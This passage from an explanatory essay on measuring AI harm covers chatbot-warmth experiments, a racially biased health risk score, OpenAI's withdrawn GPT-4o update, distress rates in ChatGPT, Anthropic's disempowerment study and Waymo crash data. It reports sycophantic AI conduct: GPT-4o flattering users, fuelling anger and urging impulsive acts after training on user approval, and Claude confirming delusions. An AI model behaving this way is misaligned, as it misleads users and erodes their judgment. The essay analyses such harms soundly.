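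Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their intention to seek AI companionship by 5.8 points. Both effects were largest around +0.5 and smaller at +1, where people seem to have found the chatbot excessive. Warm versions were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, while sadness at parting increased over the month.

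Because the curve peaks in the middle, a lower score does not always mean less harm. If a developer reduced a chatbot's warmth from +1 to +0.5, its relationship-seeking score would fall, but its users would become more attached to it. To place commercial systems on the same scale, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the replies of 100 models to 100 prompts. The median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a setting of 0.28, and models had been getting warmer, moving towards the setting with the strongest effect.

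Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and the warm and cold versions had indistinguishable effects on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects over a month. The difference for loneliness and social connection was similar, at 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10).

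Averages can hide a minority who fare badly, so Kirk and colleagues also counted people who grew sadder at parting over the month while liking the chatbot less. They regard this pattern as a sign of dependency, and 23 percent of participants showed it. They express the effect of warmth as a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected:

*number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)*

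The result was 23. Given the published odds ratio of 1.28, this corresponds to a risk of about 25 percent with a warm chatbot and 21 percent with a cold one. The number fell to 11 when people also talked about emotional matters rather than politics.

Statements about harm rates should take this form, which gives the number of extra cases caused by a measured change in behaviour. But the "harm" here is a pattern in weekly ratings, not a diagnosis or a lost job. The evidence for the figure of 23 is also modest, because it rests on a one-sided test with a *p* value of 0.025. And a relationship-seeking score doesn't measure sycophancy, since a chatbot can joke and claim to have feelings while telling users they are wrong, or agree with everything in a flat tone.

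### The effect of one point on a benchmark

Suppose a company cuts its chatbot's rate of endorsing users by 10 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues checked that their approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models did. If its endorsement rate was 80 percentage points higher than the condemning chatbot's (an invented figure), and if the effect is proportional to the change in endorsement rate, the company's users would become more willing to apologise by 0.49 × 10/80, or about 0.06 points on a 7-point scale.

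The straight line between score and outcome is a guess. Kirk's results show that people's responses to a chatbot's manner can rise and then fall. The comparisons with a neutral chatbot suggest a different shape, where users' certainty barely changes until the chatbot starts to object. To measure the relationship, researchers would have to give people several versions of one chatbot, each with a known score on a published benchmark, and record an outcome for each version. None of these experiments did this for sycophancy, toxicity or honesty.

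Such a study would have to be large, because real updates change a model less than the instructions in these experiments did. Researchers need about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 at the usual significance level. If an update has a quarter of that effect, 0.05, they need about 6,300.

The experiments would also have to measure different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they ought to apologise, but didn't check whether they did. Intentions can be a poor guide to behaviour. In Ibrahim's study, people's stated preference for advisers shifted towards the sycophantic chatbot, but the time they reported spending with others stayed the same. A follow-up a month later could ask both people in a dispute whether they had made up, which would also show whether an approving chatbot had harmed the other person, who never used it.

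Experiments like these can't measure rare and serious injuries. About 400 people talked to the approving chatbot in Cheng's live chats. Even if none of them had come to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 3/400, or 75 per 10,000 users, by a standard rule for events that don't occur in a sample. The researchers also chose low-stakes conflicts to protect participants, so the experiment left out the situations where a chatbot's approval is most dangerous.

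## Records of harm from deployed systems

Records of ordinary use can capture serious harms that experiments leave out, and they can cover millions of people with real illnesses and quarrels. But nobody randomly assigned those people to a system, and the record keepers often didn't find out what happened to those people afterwards.

### A risk score that predicted cost

The American health-care software mentioned earlier, which used predicted cost as a proxy for need, is a clear case of a score that measured the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to their diagnoses, laboratory tests and insurance claims for the year that each score was meant to predict. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for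 a programme that offers extra nursing and appointments. The software automatically selected patients in the top 3 percent, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45 percent.

The score predicted cost well for both groups, so an auditor who tested it only against cost would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients in the top 5 percent, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicts cost accurately will rank them as healthier than they are.

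The researchers used two methods to estimate how many places in the programme were affected. First, they corrected the original score by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. Second, they trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted.

| How patients reach the top 3 percent | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Original score | 17.7% |
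| Original score, corrected using patients' actual health | 46.5% |
| New model predicting total cost | 14.1% |
| New model predicting cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| New model predicting chronic conditions | 26.7% |

The 46.5 percent figure overstates what better software could achieve, because the correction uses health records that don't exist yet when the hospital chooses. A more realistic estimate is about 13 places in every 100, the difference between predicting cost and predicting illness.

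Doctors had the final say on enrolment but did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. That difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.83).

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target from cost to a mixture of cost and health, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build the change into a later version, so the reduction is a test result and doesn't show that anyone's care improved. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health-care algorithms.

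The study shows that the score underestimated the needs of Black patients, which is good evidence that some of them unfairly missed a place on the programme, an allocative harm. But even this evidence doesn't establish how many became sicker as a result, because that depends on how much the programme would have helped them.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

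Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

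User approval had probably also helped cause the problem. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the combined changes weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy. The company was therefore partly training the model on user approval and also using it to judge whether the training had worked. Randomised studies have since found that people often prefer sycophantic chatbots, so approval is a poor test for sycophancy.

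OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test, so this episode does not prove that sycophancy scores fail to predict harm. The company promised to add such tests, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model first.

We also don't know how many people the update harmed. OpenAI withdrew it after two days of monitoring early use and feedback, and its account describes what the model did but doesn't count the users harmed. Like the experiments on users, an A/B test can easily be too small to find rare injuries. Suppose, for illustration, that the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000 and that a test included 50,000 people. The test would probably include no injuries. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week,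 and if all of them had used the update, the same rate would mean 5,000 injuries.

### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15 percent, partly the same people, show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the 800 million weekly users reported around that time, 0.15 percent is 1.2 million people.

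These figures count people in danger, whatever the cause. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a plan for suicide may have made the plan long before, and the conversation may help them. In the earlier sum over situations, the figures estimate *p*, the share of use that falls into a risky situation, but they measure it per user rather than per conversation.

As with toxicity classifiers, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when what is being counted is rare. Suppose 0.025 percent of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector flags 80 percent of them but also 0.05 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07 percent of all users, and about five in seven of those flags would be false. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

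The same publication also compares test results with live use, which is rarer. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 to handle these conversations better. It reported how often the old and new versions met its standards on deliberately difficult test conversations, and estimated how much substandard replies had fallen in real traffic. The first two columns of figures below are 100 minus the published pass rates.

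| Subject | Old version fails test | New version fails test | Fall on test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests got the direction of change right each time but were less reliable about its size. For psychosis and mania, 11 percent of the original failures remained on the test, compared with an estimated 35 percent in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic, and the table suggests that the percentage improvements may not either.

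Three comparisons from a single update are limited evidence, and the test results agree with those from real traffic partly because OpenAI used the same definitions of a bad reply for both. Clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, and they agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of judgements. None of these figures shows whether fewer people came to harm.

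### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to link risky conversations to their consequences. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways a chatbot could disempower someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgements with its own, or leading them to act against their values.

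One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, such as when Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. Sharma and colleagues call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or does next. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which is dangerous only if the doctor misuses it.

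They then looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written for them to send, or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money.

These figures look like harm rates, but they could be too low or too high. They are too low if people regret a message and never tell Claude, so Sharma and colleagues regard them as probably a lower bound. They are too high if the model that reads the transcripts wrongly flags even a few conversations, since 3 false alarms in 10,000 would account for most of the 4.8. The published check on the severity ratings doesn't settle this. More than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a program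 that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show how many users would have acted the same way without Claude's agreement. Users usually sought validation and then built on it.

The findings still help in judging what benchmarks should cover. Claude distorted beliefs most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright fabrication, so a sycophancy score looks more relevant to this harm than a test of factual accuracy. But most published sycophancy tests concern checkable claims, while the distorted beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking, which nobody can check against an answer key. The distortion also usually grew over the course of a conversation, and most safety benchmarks use single prompts.

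Like OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues found that user approval can be misleading. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, which they often regretted. Users may therefore give a thumbs-down for a harm only once they have noticed it.

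### Complaints about sycophancy

Users can report effects that never appear in a transcript. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, collected by searching a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 terms related to sycophancy.

Many users found the flattery merely irritating. Others thought it had encouraged bad decisions or cut people off from their friends. Some users dealing with trauma or isolation sought out affirmation and said it helped. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT had made the anxiety worse by supplying statistics about illness on request. Accurate statistics would score well on an honesty benchmark, and many sycophancy benchmarks would not penalize them because the user made no false claim.

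The study estimates that 9.46 percent of the discussion expressed serious concern and that 1.4 percent was about addiction. Neither figure is a rate among ChatGPT users, because the researchers counted words in discussions they had found by searching for sycophancy. They say that the figures don't measure true prevalence. Several users noticed the flattery by presenting a bad idea and waiting for praise, but people who believed the praise would have had little reason to post about it, so the forum can't represent them.

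### Lawsuits and incident databases

A lawsuit can provide much better evidence about one person than a log or a forum post. The court may see the whole conversation, medical records and testimony from relatives, and together these can make a convincing case that a chatbot contributed to an injury. Incident databases collect many such cases, often from news reports, and can alert developers to a danger that no benchmark covers. Neither is a sample of all use, so neither gives a rate:

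*recorded cases = uses × harm rate × chance that a harm is recorded*

Suppose chatbot A has 500 million users and 10 lawsuits, and chatbot B has 20 million users and 2 lawsuits. B has fewer lawsuits but five times as many per user. Even the per-user comparison fails if B's users are more likely to sue, perhaps because a newspaper has covered similar cases. A sudden increase in reports could mean that a model has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have started asking about harm.

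The other difficulty is establishing causation. If 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year (a round figure for illustration), 80,000 of a service's 800 million users would die by suicide annually even if the service had no effect. Some would have discussed their plans with the chatbot. If the service raised the risk by 1 percent, 800 more people would die, and if it lowered the risk by 1 percent, 800 fewer would. Lawyers could find disturbing transcripts in either case, but the deaths that conversations prevented would not lead to lawsuits. A court has to decide whether the chatbot caused one particular death, and the parties may settle before it does.

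### Injury crashes per million miles

Harm from driverless cars can be measured directly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared its cars' record over 271 million driverless miles with that of human drivers. Its cars were involved in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%.

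A reduction of 841 injury crashes, or 82 percent, implies that Waymo's cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. That is 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers. With 185 crashes, chance alone could move the reduction only between about 79 and 85 percent. Crash records measure this harm directly, so nobody has to infer it from a proxy such as a score for smooth braking.

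The comparison with human drivers is less certain, because it depends on matching the roads and recording crashes in the same way for both. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, a reduction of 68 percent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. These objections are reasons to question the exact percentage, but they don't make it likely that Waymo's cars injure people more often than human drivers do.

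The estimate depended on a recorded outcome, a count of use (the denominator of the rate) and a comparison group. The health-care study also had all three, but its outcome was illness rather than injury caused by the software.

| | Driverless cars | Health-care software | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcome | Crashes with injuries | Diagnoses and laboratory tests | Rarely, and mostly from what users type |
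| Count of use | Miles driven | Patients scored each year | Held by companies |
| Comparison group | Human drivers | White patients with the same score | Seldom available to outsiders |

For chatbots, the easiest gap to close is how much they are used, since companies already know how many conversations they handle. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the effects of technology, thinks companies almost certainly track worrying incidents too, but says they don't publish the data or detailed methods that outsiders would need. Outcomes are the hardest to record, because a car crash involves the car itself at a known time and place, whereas a user who follows a chatbot's bad advice does so after closing the window, and the company may never hear of it.

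Companies already create comparison groups whenever they run an A/B test. When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update, it compared ratings and patterns of use, but it could also have compared signs of regret or false beliefs like those Sharma and colleagues looked for. Suppose signs of regretted actions appear in 1.8 of every 10,000 conversations with an old version and 2.7 of every 10,000 with an update. If conversations are independent, a company would need about 440,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A service with 100 million conversations a day could collect both samples from less than 1 percent of a day's traffic.

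Such a test would assign versions to users at random, so it would measure the effect of the update itself. It would still miss harm that users don't mention, and a more flattering chatbot might make users less likely to notice harm. To correct for that, the company would have to contact a random sample of users from both groups weeks later and ask what they did with the advice.
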